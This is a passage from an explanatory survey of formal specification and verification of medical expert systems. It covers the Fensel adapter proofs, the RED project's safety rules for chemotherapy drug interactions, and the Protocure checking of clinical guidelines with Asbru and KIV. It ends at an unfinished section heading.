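| GCLA | SICS, Sweden | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Designers of specification languages had to choose between expressive power and a language that a computer could run. (ML)² is so expressive that no program can decide every statement written in it, while KARL restricts the logic so that its specifications can be run as prototypes. Other languages, such as DESIRE from the Free University of Amsterdam, started from different models of expertise. Fox and his colleagues tried (ML)² for knowledge-based systems, but Lucas thought in 1995 that there was still little experience with any of these languages.

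By then, work on four of the ten had stopped, and none of the field's formal methods had reached industrial use. To show that formal methods could work on real systems, van Harmelen and Fensel had to borrow examples from conventional software, such as the cabin communication system of an Airbus. They also say that the field still needed methods for proving general properties of its specifications. They respond to worries about cost by arguing that most of the effort goes into removing ambiguities that a programmer would otherwise resolve by guessing. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements from knowledge-based systems to support it.

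### Task, method, domain and adapter

The most useful idea to come out of this work may be a way of dividing a specification, which doesn't depend on any one language. Fensel, Schönegge and colleagues, in *Specification and Verification of Knowledge-Based Systems*, divide it into four parts:

- The task definition states the goal and what kind of knowledge it requires.
- The problem-solving method describes a way of reasoning. It states what the method can achieve (its competence), the steps it takes, and the assumptions it makes about the available knowledge.
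- The domain model contains the facts about the subject and the case. It also describes general properties of these facts, and states the assumptions that connect them with the real world.
- The adapter matches the terms that the other parts use, and adds any assumptions needed for the method to achieve the task.

Builders can take the first three parts from libraries and reuse them. A method for finding faults might work for both cars and patients, for instance, but only if the knowledge in each field suits it. The adapter is where they have to deal with any mismatch. Fensel and colleagues break verification into five proof obligations:

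1. The task definition does not contradict itself.
2. If the method's assumptions hold, its steps always come to an end and deliver its stated competence.
3. The facts in the domain model, together with the assumptions about the real world, have the general properties that the model describes.
4. If the adapter's assumptions hold, the method's competence is enough to achieve the task.
5. The general properties of the domain knowledge satisfy the assumptions of the task, the method and the adapter.

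In symbols, the fourth obligation is

adapter assumptions ⊢ (method assumptions ∧ method competence → task definition)

The first three proofs are needed only once for each library part, but builders have to redo the last two for every new application. This makes the limits of a piece of knowledge, which Morell had wanted builders to record, part of the proof. A builder who omits a limit that matters cannot complete the fourth or fifth proof.

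### A missing assumption

Fensel and colleagues tested the scheme on one step of diagnosis. The input is a set of hypotheses that already explain the patient's or device's symptoms, and the task is to choose the most plausible. Formally, x is a correct answer only if

∀y (hypothesis(y) → pref(pl(y), pl(x)))

where pl gives the plausibility of a hypothesis, and pref(a, b) means that b is at least as good as a. It would be easy to compare a short list of hypotheses one by one. But a hypothesis may be any combination of broken components, and n components have 2ⁿ combinations. The team therefore used hill climbing, a method that looks at only part of the list. It starts with one hypothesis and compares it with its neighbours, for example those with one broken component fewer. It moves to the best neighbour if that is an improvement, and otherwise stops.

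Hill climbing guarantees only that its answer is at least as plausible as the neighbouring hypotheses, and a better one may lie elsewhere. The adapter has to add an assumption that rules this out. It would be enough to assume that every hypothesis is a neighbour of every other, but then the method compares them all and saves no work. The team tried a weaker assumption, that every hypothesis except the best has a more plausible neighbour. They expected to prove that hill climbing would then always reach the best hypothesis.

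An attempted proof in KIV, a theorem prover for conventional programs, failed. It assumed that every hypothesis except the most plausible has a better neighbour, but that neighbour may not be in the input. For example, suppose A, B and C are hypotheses in order of increasing plausibility, B is a neighbour of A, and C is a neighbour of B. If B does not explain the patient's symptoms, the input contains only A and C. Starting from A, the method finds no neighbour in the input, so it stops and never reaches C. The unfinished proof revealed this gap, and once the assumption required the better neighbour to be in the input, KIV completed the proof without further help.

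The attempt to prove the second obligation had already revealed other mistakes. The original method could move to an equally plausible neighbour as well as a better one, so it could alternate between two hypotheses forever. The team changed it to move only to a better one. The number of hypotheses better than the current one then falls at every move, which proves that the method stops. They had also forgotten to require at least one hypothesis in the input. The proofs took 73 steps, of which KIV chose 50 automatically. Fensel and colleagues call this a toy example and say that larger case studies are needed, but even this short and familiar method contained several errors.

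### One disorder at a time, all causes known

The same scheme can make the limits of a medical adviser explicit. Suppose the task is to identify what is wrong with a patient, and the domain model is this deliberately simplified table:

| Disorder | Findings it can produce |
|---|---|
| Heart attack | Chest pain, vomiting |
| Heart failure | Breathlessness, swollen legs |
| Pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) | Chest pain, breathlessness |

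The method looks for rows that contain all the patient's findings, and reports the disorder if exactly one row does. For a patient with chest pain and breathlessness, it reports a pulmonary embolism.

The adapter needs two assumptions to prove that the report is correct. The patient must have only one disorder, which accounts for all the findings. All causes must be known, so that the table lists the disorder and every finding it can produce. The row for the true disorder then contains all the patient's findings. The method reports a disorder only when no other row contains them all, so the disorder it reports must be the true one.

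These assumptions also make the method practical. With 20 disorders, it has to check only 20 rows, whereas there would be more than a million combinations if a patient could have any number of the disorders at once. Fensel and colleagues say that such methods generally need assumptions because most of the problems would otherwise take too long to solve.

A program can check some properties of the table. For example, no row should contain all the findings of another row, because the method could then never report the disorder with the shorter list. The table above passes this test. But no test of the table can establish that chest pain and breathlessness have no other cause. The proof takes this as an assumption about the real world.

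Three hypothetical patients each have chest pain and breathlessness and no other findings. One has a pulmonary embolism. Another has had a heart attack and also has heart failure, which breaks the assumption of a single disorder. The third has pneumonia, which is not in the table. The program receives the same information about all three and reports an embolism each time. Any proof that the assumptions held for the next patient would have to start from that information, so it would apply equally to all three, and its conclusion would be false for two of them. An X-ray might reveal the pneumonia, but the same problem would remain for any disorders that the longer list of findings could not separate.

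Sometimes the findings show that an assumption has failed. No row contains both vomiting and swollen legs, so if a patient has both, either the patient has more than one disorder or the table is incomplete. The program can then refuse to answer and refer the case to a doctor. A check like this has to run for each patient, as the safety rules in the RED project did.

Lucas is less keen on programs refusing to give a diagnosis. He describes a patient with chest pain, vomiting, breathlessness and bluish skin, but no swelling. In his small knowledge base, a heart attack does not explain the breathlessness or the bluish skin, and heart failure always causes swelling. A program that requires a diagnosis to explain every finding therefore returns none. Lucas thinks this requirement is too strict, since no knowledge base covers all of medicine, and he would accept the diagnosis that explains the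 most findings, which here is a heart attack. This makes the program more useful but removes the warning that the case may lie outside its limits. Such a program should at least show the doctor which findings remain unexplained.

Builders can also keep the method and weaken the task, which Fensel and colleagues allow for when a method cannot meet the original goal. The program could list every disorder in the table that could produce all the findings by itself, instead of identifying what is wrong with the patient. The doctor would have to remember that this list is not a diagnosis, but the program would no longer need to assume that the patient has only one disorder or that the table includes every disorder. For the three patients with chest pain and breathlessness, its answer would still be a pulmonary embolism, but that answer would now be correct for all three, provided the table's rows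 are right.

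## The RED project: consistent rules, unsafe advice

An answer that follows correctly from the rules can still lead to harm. If the program diagnoses an embolism in a patient who has pneumonia, and a doctor acts on that diagnosis, the patient risks bleeding from blood-thinning drugs and gets no antibiotic. In the early 1990s, a British project called RED (Rigorously Engineered Decisions) studied how advice could be unsafe even when the rules and software behind it passed their checks, and what builders could do about it.

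By then people outside research had begun to worry about expert systems. *Safe expert systems* (Fox, 1990) mentions a British television programme about their dangers and calls for restrictions on unsupervised systems where safety is at stake. Fox thought a disaster would be even worse if nobody could establish its cause afterwards.

RED was a three-year, £1.3 million project, according to Tech Monitor. The British government and its science research council funded it. The Imperial Cancer Research Fund, where Fox worked, was to build a program for managing cancer patients. Lloyd's Register, which assesses the safety of ships, planned one for judging the safety of systems on ships and in nuclear power stations. Researchers at Queen Mary and Westfield College in London studied how a program could represent general ideas of safety, such as "fail-safe". Integral Solutions, an expert systems company,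 hoped to license the resulting tools. The law firm Masons looked into who should be sued if things went wrong, and how a builder could avoid a charge of negligence.

### How sound rules give unsafe advice

In *Expert systems for safety-critical applications* (1994), Fox, Hammond and colleagues distinguish intrinsic from consequential safety. Intrinsic safety requires that the knowledge base be free of errors and that the software applying it work as intended. Consequential safety concerns the effects of the advice. Knowledge of a field is always incomplete and often uncertain, and people may not understand where it stops applying. A system with no demonstrable error in its knowledge base, and with software that runs exactly as intended, can therefore still give poor or even dangerous advice. Fox and colleagues regard this as inevitable in any practical system on a subject that nobody fully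 understands.

Two rules for cancer patients, much simplified, show how it can happen:

- If a patient is due for the next treatment cycle, give cisplatin.
- If a patient has a serious bacterial infection, give gentamicin.

Each rule is reasonable on its own. Cisplatin is a common chemotherapy drug, and chemotherapy makes infections more likely, so some patients will meet both rules' conditions. But both drugs can damage the kidneys, and together they are more dangerous than either alone.

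The checkers described earlier would find nothing wrong with these two rules. The ONCOCIN checker would put them in separate tables because they concern different drugs. KB-Reducer would report a conflict only if experts had declared that nobody may receive both drugs. The rules contain no loop, and neither is redundant. There is also no gap, because a patient who meets both conditions gets an answer.

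### What a better specification could have caught

This example supports only part of the argument, because oncologists know about the danger and someone left it out of the knowledge base. If an expert adds the constraint that nobody may receive cisplatin and gentamicin together, KB-Reducer will report the two rules, although neither has changed. Whether a knowledge base has a "demonstrable error" therefore depends on what the specification contains. Each new safety property turns some consequential failures into intrinsic ones, which a checker can find.

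A knowledge base can be incomplete in two ways. It may lack a fact that is in a textbook, in which case a better specification or a more careful reading of textbooks could have caught the failure. Or it may lack a fact that nobody in medicine has discovered yet. Before anyone had noticed that one drug worsens the effects of another, a specification could have forbidden the combination only by luck.

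Harm that comes from uncertainty is harder to prevent by specification. Suppose a drug helps 80 patients in 100 and seriously harms 2, and nobody can tell in advance which 2. Giving the drug may be the best advice available, even though it will harm some patients. A specification can't require the program to identify those patients, but it can require the program to state the risk or to ask for a blood test within a week, which may limit the harm.

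A program can guard against an applicability limit only if someone knows about it. If researchers tested a dose only on adults under 65, the builder can record this as an assumption, as in the adapters of Fensel and colleagues, and the program can refer older patients to a doctor. Without such a check, the user may not notice the failure. Fox and Krause call it especially worrying that an expert system's performance can collapse outside the cases its builders provided for, with no obvious sign to the user. But a limit may also depend on something the researchers never measured, such as an inherited trait that slows the breakdown of the drug, and then nobody could have recorded it.

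So Fox and colleagues seem right that some unsafe advice is inevitable, but only where it comes from ignorance that the whole field shares. Much unsafe advice may come from known facts that were left out of the knowledge base, and builders can do something about those omissions before any patient is harmed. The argument alone doesn't show how much unsafe advice comes from each source. Robertson (1997), in *Guest Editorial*, sees a similar difficulty. He thinks that many methods for building knowledge-based systems are at least as rigorous as those of conventional software engineering, and that the trouble comes from applying them to subjects that people understand imperfectly.

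### The hazards in cancer protocols

The cancer team tried to bring more of the known dangers into its system. *Prevention, detection and amelioration of adverse events in protocol-based decision support* (Hammond, Harris and colleagues, 1994) describes the safety review they carried out before implementing OaSiS, a program to help doctors follow cancer trial protocols. OaSiS owed much to ONCOCIN, but its builders designed it as a shell, an engine that works with any protocol in a suitable format. The team analysed many written protocols and discussed them with clinical and pharmacy staff. The longer account, *Safety and decision support in oncology* (1994), describes the work as combining informal and formal analysis, based on a detailed study of the field.

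The chemotherapy dose that works best against a tumour is often close to one that could kill the patient. Chemotherapy suppresses the bone marrow, so patients may have too few white cells to fight infection and too few platelets to stop bleeding. It also damages the lining of the gut, which causes weight loss and dehydration and lets infection in. As the total dose builds up, bleomycin can scar the lungs and adriamycin can weaken the heart. The way staff give a drug can also cause harm. Patients had died after receiving a wrong dose of methotrexate, or another drug, by injection into the fluid around the spinal cord.

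Protocols deal with these dangers in three ways. To prevent harm, staff may give fluids before a treatment that causes vomiting, or antibiotics before an infection starts. To detect it, they collect data on a fixed schedule, which ran for 44 weeks in one bone cancer trial. To reduce harm that has begun, they may, for instance, lower the dose of certain drugs when the white cell count falls. Lucas explains that OaSiS could calculate the new dose from equations and the patient's laboratory results.

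The review covered only the use of computers to apply protocols. It left out machines that deliver treatment, such as those for radiotherapy, and the risks to staff who handle the drugs.

### Four general safety rules

Hammond and colleagues noticed that many of the precautions had the same form, and rewrote them as general rules that name no drug or disease. They set out four in detail:

- Prevention: if a necessary part of the plan has a hazardous effect, add an action that helps to avoid the effect and is compatible with the plan.
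- Warning: if a necessary action becomes hazardous when someone performs it incorrectly, warn about it. Piroxantrone, for example, has to enter the blood slowly because it can cause seizures.
- Aggravation: during a necessary action with a hazardous effect, avoid anything that makes the effect worse or more likely, if there is an alternative that does not.
- Loss of benefit: avoid anything that makes a necessary treatment less effective, if it is unnecessary or has an alternative. Aspirin weakens one form of interferon, for instance, while indomethacin, another painkiller, does not.

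Staff must shake one hormone preparation well before giving it, but must never shake GM-CSF, a protein that stimulates the growth of white blood cells. A general rule about shaking would therefore be useless, but the warning rule covers both drugs once the knowledge base records what goes wrong with each.

The same approach can help people write protocols. If the knowledge base holds enough pharmacology, a program can use the prevention rule to draft a new protocol's safety clauses. Hammond, Sergot and Wyatt (1996), in *Safety reasoning in medical decision support*, report reusing the knowledge from OaSiS to generate clauses semi-automatically in this way. But the earlier paper includes the caveat that highly trained doctors might find the results patronising.

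### From cisplatin to a rejected prescription

OaSiS recommended a treatment, and the doctor could change it. The program then checked the changes, using the aggravation and loss-of-benefit rules as integrity constraints. Lucas gives a version of the aggravation rule in logic. With shorter names, and ¬ for "not", it is

¬(suggested(a, plan) ∧ part_of(b, plan) ∧ produces(b, e) ∧ hazardous(e) ∧ aggravates(a, e) ∧ avoidable(a, plan))

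for all actions a and b and every effect e. In words, nobody may add an avoidable action that worsens a hazardous effect of something already in the plan.

Suppose a patient whose plan includes cisplatin develops an infection, and the doctor adds gentamicin. The check goes as follows:

1. The doctor's entry provides suggested(gentamicin, plan).
2. The protocol provides part_of(cisplatin, plan).
3. The knowledge base records that cisplatin can produce kidney damage and that kidney damage is hazardous.
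4. It also records that gentamicin aggravates kidney damage.
5. Another antibiotic would treat the infection without this effect, so gentamicin is avoidable.

All six conditions hold, which the constraint forbids. The knowledge base and the constraint were consistent before the doctor's entry, but adding it makes them inconsistent, so the doctor would have to look for a safer antibiotic. Lucas explains the same technique with a program for designing dentures, where one constraint requires an artificial tooth to lie on the arch of the jaw. An inconsistency there points to a problem with the proposed design, whereas in the checks on ONCOCIN it pointed to a problem with the rules.

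The prevention rule works in the other direction, because it adds an action to the plan:

necessary(b, plan) ∧ produces(b, e) ∧ hazardous(e) ∧ helps_avoid(a, e) ∧ compatible(a, plan) → should_do(a, plan)

Methotrexate suppresses the bone marrow, and folinic acid helps limit the damage. If b is methotrexate, e is bone marrow suppression and a is folinic acid, the rule concludes that the patient should get folinic acid.

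This example also shows that two safety rules can conflict. Folinic acid counteracts methotrexate, so giving it too early also protects the tumour. The loss-of-benefit rule might therefore forbid the drug that the prevention rule calls for. The builder can avoid the conflict by recording folinic acid as necessary and without an alternative. The sensible solution is to give it some time after the methotrexate, but neither rule covers timing.

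The aggravation rule has the same defect. Hammond and colleagues say that doctors should avoid gentamicin during and immediately after cisplatin treatment. The logical version above forbids gentamicin as long as cisplatin is part of the plan, even if the patient had the last dose weeks ago. The order of drugs can also matter. Doctors always give taxol before cisplatin because the reverse can cause a severe shortage of white blood cells.

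### Weighing arguments without trading away safety

The aggravation rule applies after the doctor has made a choice. The RED partners also wanted the program to use safety rules in its own decisions. They started from the procedure for weighing arguments that Fox and Krause had specified at the Cancer Research Fund. Tech Monitor reports that the partners planned to add a "safety argumentation manager" to the applications.

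Weighing alone could give dangerous advice if every argument counts the same. Suppose there are three arguments for gentamicin: it kills the bacterium, the clinic has it in stock, and the nurses are used to it. The one argument against it is the danger to the kidneys. A second antibiotic also kills the bacterium, but the clinic would have to order it. Gentamicin has 3 out of 4 arguments in its favour and the other drug has 1 out of 2, so gentamicin wins even though the patient could lose a kidney.

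Fox and Krause's scheme partly solves this problem, because it allows arguments about other arguments. If a laboratory report shows that the bacterium resists gentamicin, the program can discount the argument that gentamicin would kill it. But this doesn't help in the case above, where all four arguments are sound and an argument about convenience counts as much as one about kidney failure.

With an explicit safety rule, the program does not need to give kidney failure a weight. It can collect the arguments as before, remove any option that breaks the aggravation rule, and compare the rest. Only the second antibiotic remains. The program can also report which safety rule excluded gentamicin and why, so the doctor can challenge the decision. If no option remained, the program would have to refer the decision to the doctor.

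If gentamicin were the only drug that could save the patient from a fatal infection, strictly prohibiting it would be worse than any damage to the kidneys. The aggravation rule's last condition allows for this case, because the rule applies only when gentamicin is avoidable. The program would then allow the prescription, but this rule alone would not warn the doctor about the kidneys, so a separate warning for unavoidable hazards would be a sensible addition. Whoever decides when gentamicin counts as "avoidable" must still make the hard choice between infection and kidney damage, perhaps years before the patient arrives.

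### A logic for duties and time

Hammond and colleagues considered the first version of the rules a reasonable start, but it could not express the order of events, or the duties and permissions that fill the protocols. They were therefore experimenting with a modal logic, which adds operators that qualify a statement, for example as obligatory. Their operators were these:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
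| [RECO] a | The program can recommend action a |
| [SAFE] a | Action a is safe |
| [AUTH] a | Someone has authorised action a |
| [PREF] (a, b) | Action a is preferable to action b |
| [OBLG] f | Action or property f is obligatory |
| [t₁, t₂] f | Action f takes place, or property f is true, from time t₁ to t₂ |

Duties need an operator because people sometimes fail to carry them out. If a protocol's instruction to give folinic acid appears in the knowledge base as the plain statement "the patient gets folinic acid", and the nurse then records that the patient did not get it, the knowledge base contradicts itself. Putting [OBLG] in front of the instruction avoids the contradiction. The two entries then mean that the patient should have had the drug but did not, which the program can report as a breach.

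The logic represents each state of affairs as a possible world, and an action leads from the present world to another. This suits treatment, because a patient's condition keeps changing and the plan has to change with it. With the time operator, an analyst could write the rule for gentamicin more exactly:

- If [t₁, t₂] give(cisplatin) holds, then giving gentamicin is not safe at any time from t₁ to t₂ + k.

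Here k is the length of "immediately afterwards". The logic requires a specific number but provides no basis for choosing it.

Some of the operators are easier for a program to reason with than others. The team had a procedure for translating rules that use only time, safety, recommendation and authorisation into ordinary first-order logic, for which many reasoning programs exist. Rules about obligation and preference cannot in general be translated this way. Protocols contain many obligations, so the statements that most needed the new logic were also the hardest to check automatically.

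An analyst could use such a logic to prove that the system never recommends an action unless it has established that the action is safe:

[RECO] a → [SAFE] a

The proof would show, for every rule that can lead to a recommendation, that the rule's conditions guarantee safety. One might also try to prove that no plan can require and forbid the same drug at the same time, and the attempt would expose the conflict over folinic acid.

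Like any proof about a knowledge base, these proofs would assume that its statements about the world are true. Experts have to decide whether kidney damage is hazardous, whether gentamicin aggravates it, and whether another antibiotic is good enough. If they set k at two days but the kidneys need ten days to recover, the proofs would still succeed.

"Safe" can mean more than one thing. In *Safety Logics*, Bell and Huang (1998) develop one logic for absolute safety and another for normal safety, which considers how actions normally turn out. Bell was also an author of the 1994 paper on RED. If absolute safety means that no possible outcome is harmful, hardly any chemotherapy would qualify. A system that treats cancer therefore needs a weaker notion of safety, but a proof of safety in that weaker sense doesn't cover unusual patients, who may be the most at risk.

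### Gaps in the safety rules

A critic could reply that RED has only moved the problem to its general safety rules, which are also a knowledge base written by people with limited knowledge and so must also be incomplete. Hammond and colleagues give some evidence for this. Some protocols rule out certain reasons for changing a treatment. One says that a high level of bilirubin, a substance that often builds up in liver disease, is not a reason to lower the dose of etoposide. The team did not yet know how to handle such instructions, where a possible hazard has appeared but the right response is to leave the dose unchanged.

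The wording of the rules also has gaps. Suppose a patient takes a herbal supplement that worsens kidney damage and has no substitute. Hammond and colleagues' aggravation rule forbids only actions that have an alternative, so it doesn't forbid the supplement, even though the patient could stop taking it. Their loss-of-benefit rule covers unnecessary actions as well as those with an alternative. Lucas's version of the aggravation rule closes the gap if "avoidable" includes things a patient can do without.

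Missing facts are a more serious weakness. If nobody has recorded that gentamicin aggravates kidney damage, step 4 of the check fails, the constraint remains satisfied, and the prescription goes through. The program thus treats an unknown danger as no danger. The condition [RECO] a → [SAFE] a instead lets the program recommend only what it can show to be safe. But to show that a drug is safe, it would need facts about how the drug interacts with everything else the patient takes. Few drugs have such complete records, so the program might recommend almost nothing. Builders have to choose whether to risk recommending a dangerous drug or withholding a safe one, and they could reasonably choose differently for a painkiller than for a drug that suppresses the bone marrow.

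General rules still have advantages. Fifty drugs form 1,225 pairs, and someone who lists the dangerous ones by hand will probably miss a few. The aggravation rule needs only the effects of each drug. If one entry records that cisplatin damages the kidneys and another that a new antibiotic makes kidney damage worse, the rule connects them, even if nobody has considered the two drugs together. The loss-of-benefit rule saves less work, because "aspirin weakens interferon" is already a fact about a pair. A group of doctors can also read and debate four general rules, but hardly hundreds of specific ones.

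A later European project planned to use both the safety rules and a decision model from the same line of work to manage cancer protocols. Its description on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, overstates what the rules can do by presenting them as a technique for dealing with unforeseeable hazards. The rules can uncover a combination nobody foresaw, as long as someone has recorded the separate effects that make it dangerous, but they can't uncover an effect nobody has observed.

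RED also could not yet show that the rules made patients safer. When Hammond and colleagues described the rules, OaSiS was about to begin a preliminary field trial in a cancer clinic. Useful evidence would include how many dangerous changes the rules stopped and how often they flagged a change that was right for the patient.

### Safety as a separate job

The ideas from this research reached a wider audience in *Safe and Sound* (2000), a book by Fox and Subrata Das, who had worked on OaSiS and its logic. It combines methods from software engineering with a systematic way of building intelligent agents, programs that make decisions and carry out plans. *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems* (Fox, 2001) summarises the book's three parts. The first explains the medical background and PROforma, the authors' language for specifying such agents. The second deals with safety and hazards,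 and the third gives the formal logic.

Fox writes that he and Das turned to logic programming because a cancer institute would use their programs in real patient care. They wanted design tools with a foundation strong enough to give "some guarantees of quality and integrity". That wording is suitably modest, since quality and integrity are mostly matters of intrinsic safety, where logic has most to offer.

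Three years later, Fox and Thomson (2003), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, set logic among other methods. They state that nobody can prove a medical knowledge base clinically complete or objectively correct, since it can only try to capture current opinion. But programs can help to prove that it meets technical requirements such as consistency. They identify four approaches to quality and safety in the literature, and each could help in the case of cisplatin and gentamicin:

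| Approach | What it could contribute |
|---|---|
| Rigorous software engineering | The program applies the aggravation rule whenever its conditions hold |
| Quality control of the medical content | Experts check that the entries on both drugs mention the kidneys |
| Hazard management while the system runs | The program monitors prescriptions and can step in |
| Full documentation | Doctors can see which dangers the program checks for |

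Fox and Thomson don't recommend all of this for every system. Formal specification and verification are difficult, few people have the skills, and the cost could discourage companies from making useful products. They borrow a principle from the power and aerospace industries, that developers should make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". A team would start with a short hazard analysis and place its system on one of four levels:

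1. Bad advice could cause significant, avoidable harm, for example by recommending a drug that this patient must not have.
2. The advice should cause no harm, but the system may overlook a condition that needs treatment.
3. The system neither creates nor misses a present danger, but may fail to anticipate a later one.
4. Nothing the system does could affect a patient's health.

Systems on the first three levels would get a fuller hazard analysis and safety work separate from the usual quality checks. The design must address every hazard the team identifies, and testers must show that it does. A document called a safety case records the hazards, the design changes, and the arguments that the changes are sufficient. Where the risk is significant, users should be able to read a summary of it from within the program.

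The levels are meant only as a basis for discussion. One weakness of the scheme is that developers assign the level at the start, when they know least about how people will use the system. A hazard they overlook will be missing from the first analysis and probably from the safety case too. They may even assign the system to level 4 because they missed the hazard, and at that level nobody looks for it again.

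The scheme also addresses who is legally responsible when a program gives bad advice, a question Masons had studied for RED. In 2003 Fox and Thomson knew of no court decision on it. They obtained a legal opinion that a supplier would almost certainly owe a duty of care to both patients and doctors, and that disclaimers would give little protection. They suggest that a documented safety process could show that an accident was unavoidable given the state of medical knowledge, and not the result of negligence. This distinction roughly corresponds to whether a fact missing from the knowledge base was already known in medicine.

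Fox and Thomson also want systems to keep records in use, as aircraft do with flight recorders. One log would hold the patient data, decisions and orders, another the program's internal operations, and users should have an easy way to report problems. These records matter most for dangers that are still unknown, which no specification can cover. If nobody yet knew that gentamicin adds to the harm from cisplatin, nobody could write a constraint forbidding the combination, but an analyst who compared the logs with later kidney tests might discover the danger.

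## Clinical guidelines checked as programs

The first version of RED's safety rules could not express that folinic acid must be given only after methotrexate has had time to attack the tumour. Treatment guidelines, the recommendations that medical associations publish for particular conditions, contain many instructions like this. They specify the order of actions, the intervals between tests, and how treatment should change if the patient gets worse. They also often call for staff to give one treatment while watching for the effects of another. Hospitals often draw guidelines as flow charts. In *Towards computerizing intensive care sedation guidelines*, Ongenae, De Backere and colleagues (2010) list what these charts tend to leave out, including definitions, the timing of events and treatment with several drugs at once.

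Such a guideline resembles a computer program that runs several processes concurrently. In the early 2000s, researchers began checking guidelines with tools made for concurrent programs.

### Always and eventually

Checking if-then rules one case at a time can miss faults that only develop over days. Suppose a patient takes a drug every day, and a daily blood test decides what happens next:

| Toxicity in today's test | Action |
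|---|---|
| None | Keep the dose |
| Mild | Halve the dose |
| Severe | Stop the drug |

Every result leads to exactly one action, so a decision-table checker would find no conflicts or gaps. But a patient whose toxicity stays mild gets half the dose, then a quarter, then an eighth, and never stops taking the drug.

Temporal logic can express what is wrong here. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic, chiefly □ for "always" (at every moment from now on) and ◇ for "eventually" (now or at some later moment). The requirement "whenever toxicity is detected, the drug is eventually stopped" becomes

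□(toxicity → ◇stopped)

A model checker would search for a run of the plan that breaks this property, and the patient with permanent mild toxicity is one. It might equally report a patient whose toxicity disappears after the first halving and who then stays on the lower dose. Doctors would probably be content with that, so in this case the property needs correcting and the plan doesn't. A better version, with ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", is

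□(toxicity → ◇(stopped ∨ ¬toxicity))

Now only a patient whose toxicity never goes away counts as a violation. One way to repair the plan is to stop the drug after three mild results in a row.

However, "eventually" sets no deadline, so a plan that stopped the drug after a year of toxicity would also satisfy the property. Medical requirements usually need a time limit, such as 24 hours, and having to track elapsed time makes checking much harder.

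### The jaundice guideline in Asbru

Protocure, a European-funded project, set out to check published guidelines in this way. According to its description on CORDIS, it would measure its success by the number of errors it uncovered. Ten Teije, Marcos and colleagues (2006), in *Improving medical protocols by formal methods*, report the results for two guidelines, one from the American Academy of Pediatrics on jaundice in healthy newborns and one from the Dutch Association of General Practitioners on type 2 diabetes. Both were reputable documents that had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Dutch doctors used the diabetes guideline every day.

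Newborns get jaundice when bilirubin builds up in the blood. The jaundice often clears up without treatment, but high bilirubin levels can harm the nervous system. Doctors can lower the level with phototherapy, which exposes the baby to light, and in severe cases with an exchange transfusion. The guideline covers this in ten pages of text, tables and a flow chart.

The team rewrote both guidelines in Asbru, a language for medical plans. An Asbru plan can contain smaller plans, and its author specifies whether these run in sequence, in parallel or in any order. Each plan can also have conditions for starting, finishing and giving up, and intentions, which state what it is supposed to achieve. For intensive phototherapy, one intention is that bilirubin falls by at least 1 milligram per decilitre within four to six hours. Asbru records the timing of such a condition like this:

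bilirubin has fallen in [[4h, –], [–, 6h], [–, –]] SELF

SELF is the moment the plan started. The first bracket gives the earliest and latest start of the period, the second its earliest and latest end, and the third its shortest and longest duration. A dash means the value is unspecified. The period here begins no earlier than four hours after treatment starts and ends no later than six hours after treatment starts.

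The finished model of the jaundice guideline had about 40 plans and filled 18 pages, even in a simplified notation. While writing the two models, the team kept finding passages that it could not interpret satisfactorily:

| Anomaly | Jaundice | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 1 | 4 |
| Incompleteness | 10 | 38 |
| Inconsistency | 6 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 17 | 44 |

The jaundice guideline is ambiguous about whether "jaundiced", "clinically jaundiced" and "clinically significant jaundice by medical judgement" mean the same thing. One of its gaps is that it warns of a "rapid" rise in bilirubin without giving a rate. The inconsistencies are more troubling. The guideline applies only to healthy newborns, which it defines to exclude babies with jaundice in their first 24 hours, yet it tells staff to measure bilirubin in those babies.

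Translating the text into Asbru exposed all 61 anomalies before anyone attempted a proof. An attentive reader could have found many of them without formal tools, but the guidelines had already been through expert review. A formal language makes such passages hard to skip because someone encoding a word like "rapid" has to replace it with a specific condition.

Three medical experts judged a selection of the problems. They considered most of those in the jaundice guideline clinically minor, though one expert, who also worked on guidelines, thought some showed a serious lack of care. They rated about half the problems in the diabetes guideline as not very serious and the rest as very serious, with one of these extremely serious.

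### What the theorem prover added

A proof also needs an exact account of what an Asbru plan does, so the team defined plan behaviour in terms of states. A plan is inactive until its parent plan calls for it. It is then considered, and if its starting conditions hold, it becomes ready and then active. It ends as completed, aborted (if it started but did not finish) or rejected (if it never started). The team used these definitions to translate the jaundice plans for KIV, the theorem prover that Fensel and colleagues had used on hill climbing. Up to 80 per cent of the translation could be automated. The team found no new faults in the guideline at this step, but did find unclear points in Asbru.

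*Verification of medical guidelines with KIV* (Schmitt, Balser and Reif, 2008) explains how a later version of the tool carries out such a proof. KIV executes the plan one step at a time, with symbols in place of a particular patient's data. Wherever the next step depends on the patient, the proof branches, so it covers every possible patient. If the plan contains a loop, the user has to supply an invariant, and KIV does most of the rest automatically.

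For the jaundice guideline, ten Teije and colleagues first tried to prove the intention of intensive phototherapy. In simplified form, with t for the time since treatment began, it is

□(treatment active ∧ 4 h ≤ t ≤ 6 h → bilirubin has fallen by at least 1)

KIV found a proof of more than a thousand steps without help, but only after earlier attempts had revealed mistakes in how the team had formulated the intention. The theorem holds because the plan ends the treatment if a baby's bilirubin does not fall enough, so the only babies still under treatment are those whose level has fallen. It would still hold if the lamp were broken, because the plan would then end the treatment for every baby, so the proof does not show that a baby's bilirubin will fall.

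The other published example was harder. A separate group had drawn up criteria for judging how well clinics treat jaundice. One criterion allows at most one bilirubin test after phototherapy ends. Because the group had not written it for this guideline, it was a more independent test than the guideline's own intentions.

The proof failed. In the model, staff measure bilirubin every 12 to 24 hours during treatment, and observation counts as part of treatment. If a baby has phototherapy once and then stays under observation for more than a day, staff can take a second measurement. The team found that the criterion does hold under three assumptions:

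- Bilirubin is normal when phototherapy ends.
- Observation lasts less than 24 hours.
- Bilirubin is still normal after the observation.

KIV could then complete the proof, which took thousands of steps. Medical experts confirmed that the assumptions describe most newborns. The failed proof had revealed which assumptions were missing, as with the adapters of Fensel and colleagues, but not whether the guideline or the criterion should change. A baby whose bilirubin rises again may well need another test, and a clinic that gave this good care by following the guideline would then score badly on the criterion.

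The project took more than a person-year and required a medical expert, someone trained in Asbru and someone trained in KIV. Ten Teije and colleagues expected later projects to need less effort, since this was the first attempt of its kind. But their figures suggest that a project aiming to find errors in guidelines could stop after the modelling and still get most of the benefit.

### Four hundred properties in an afternoon

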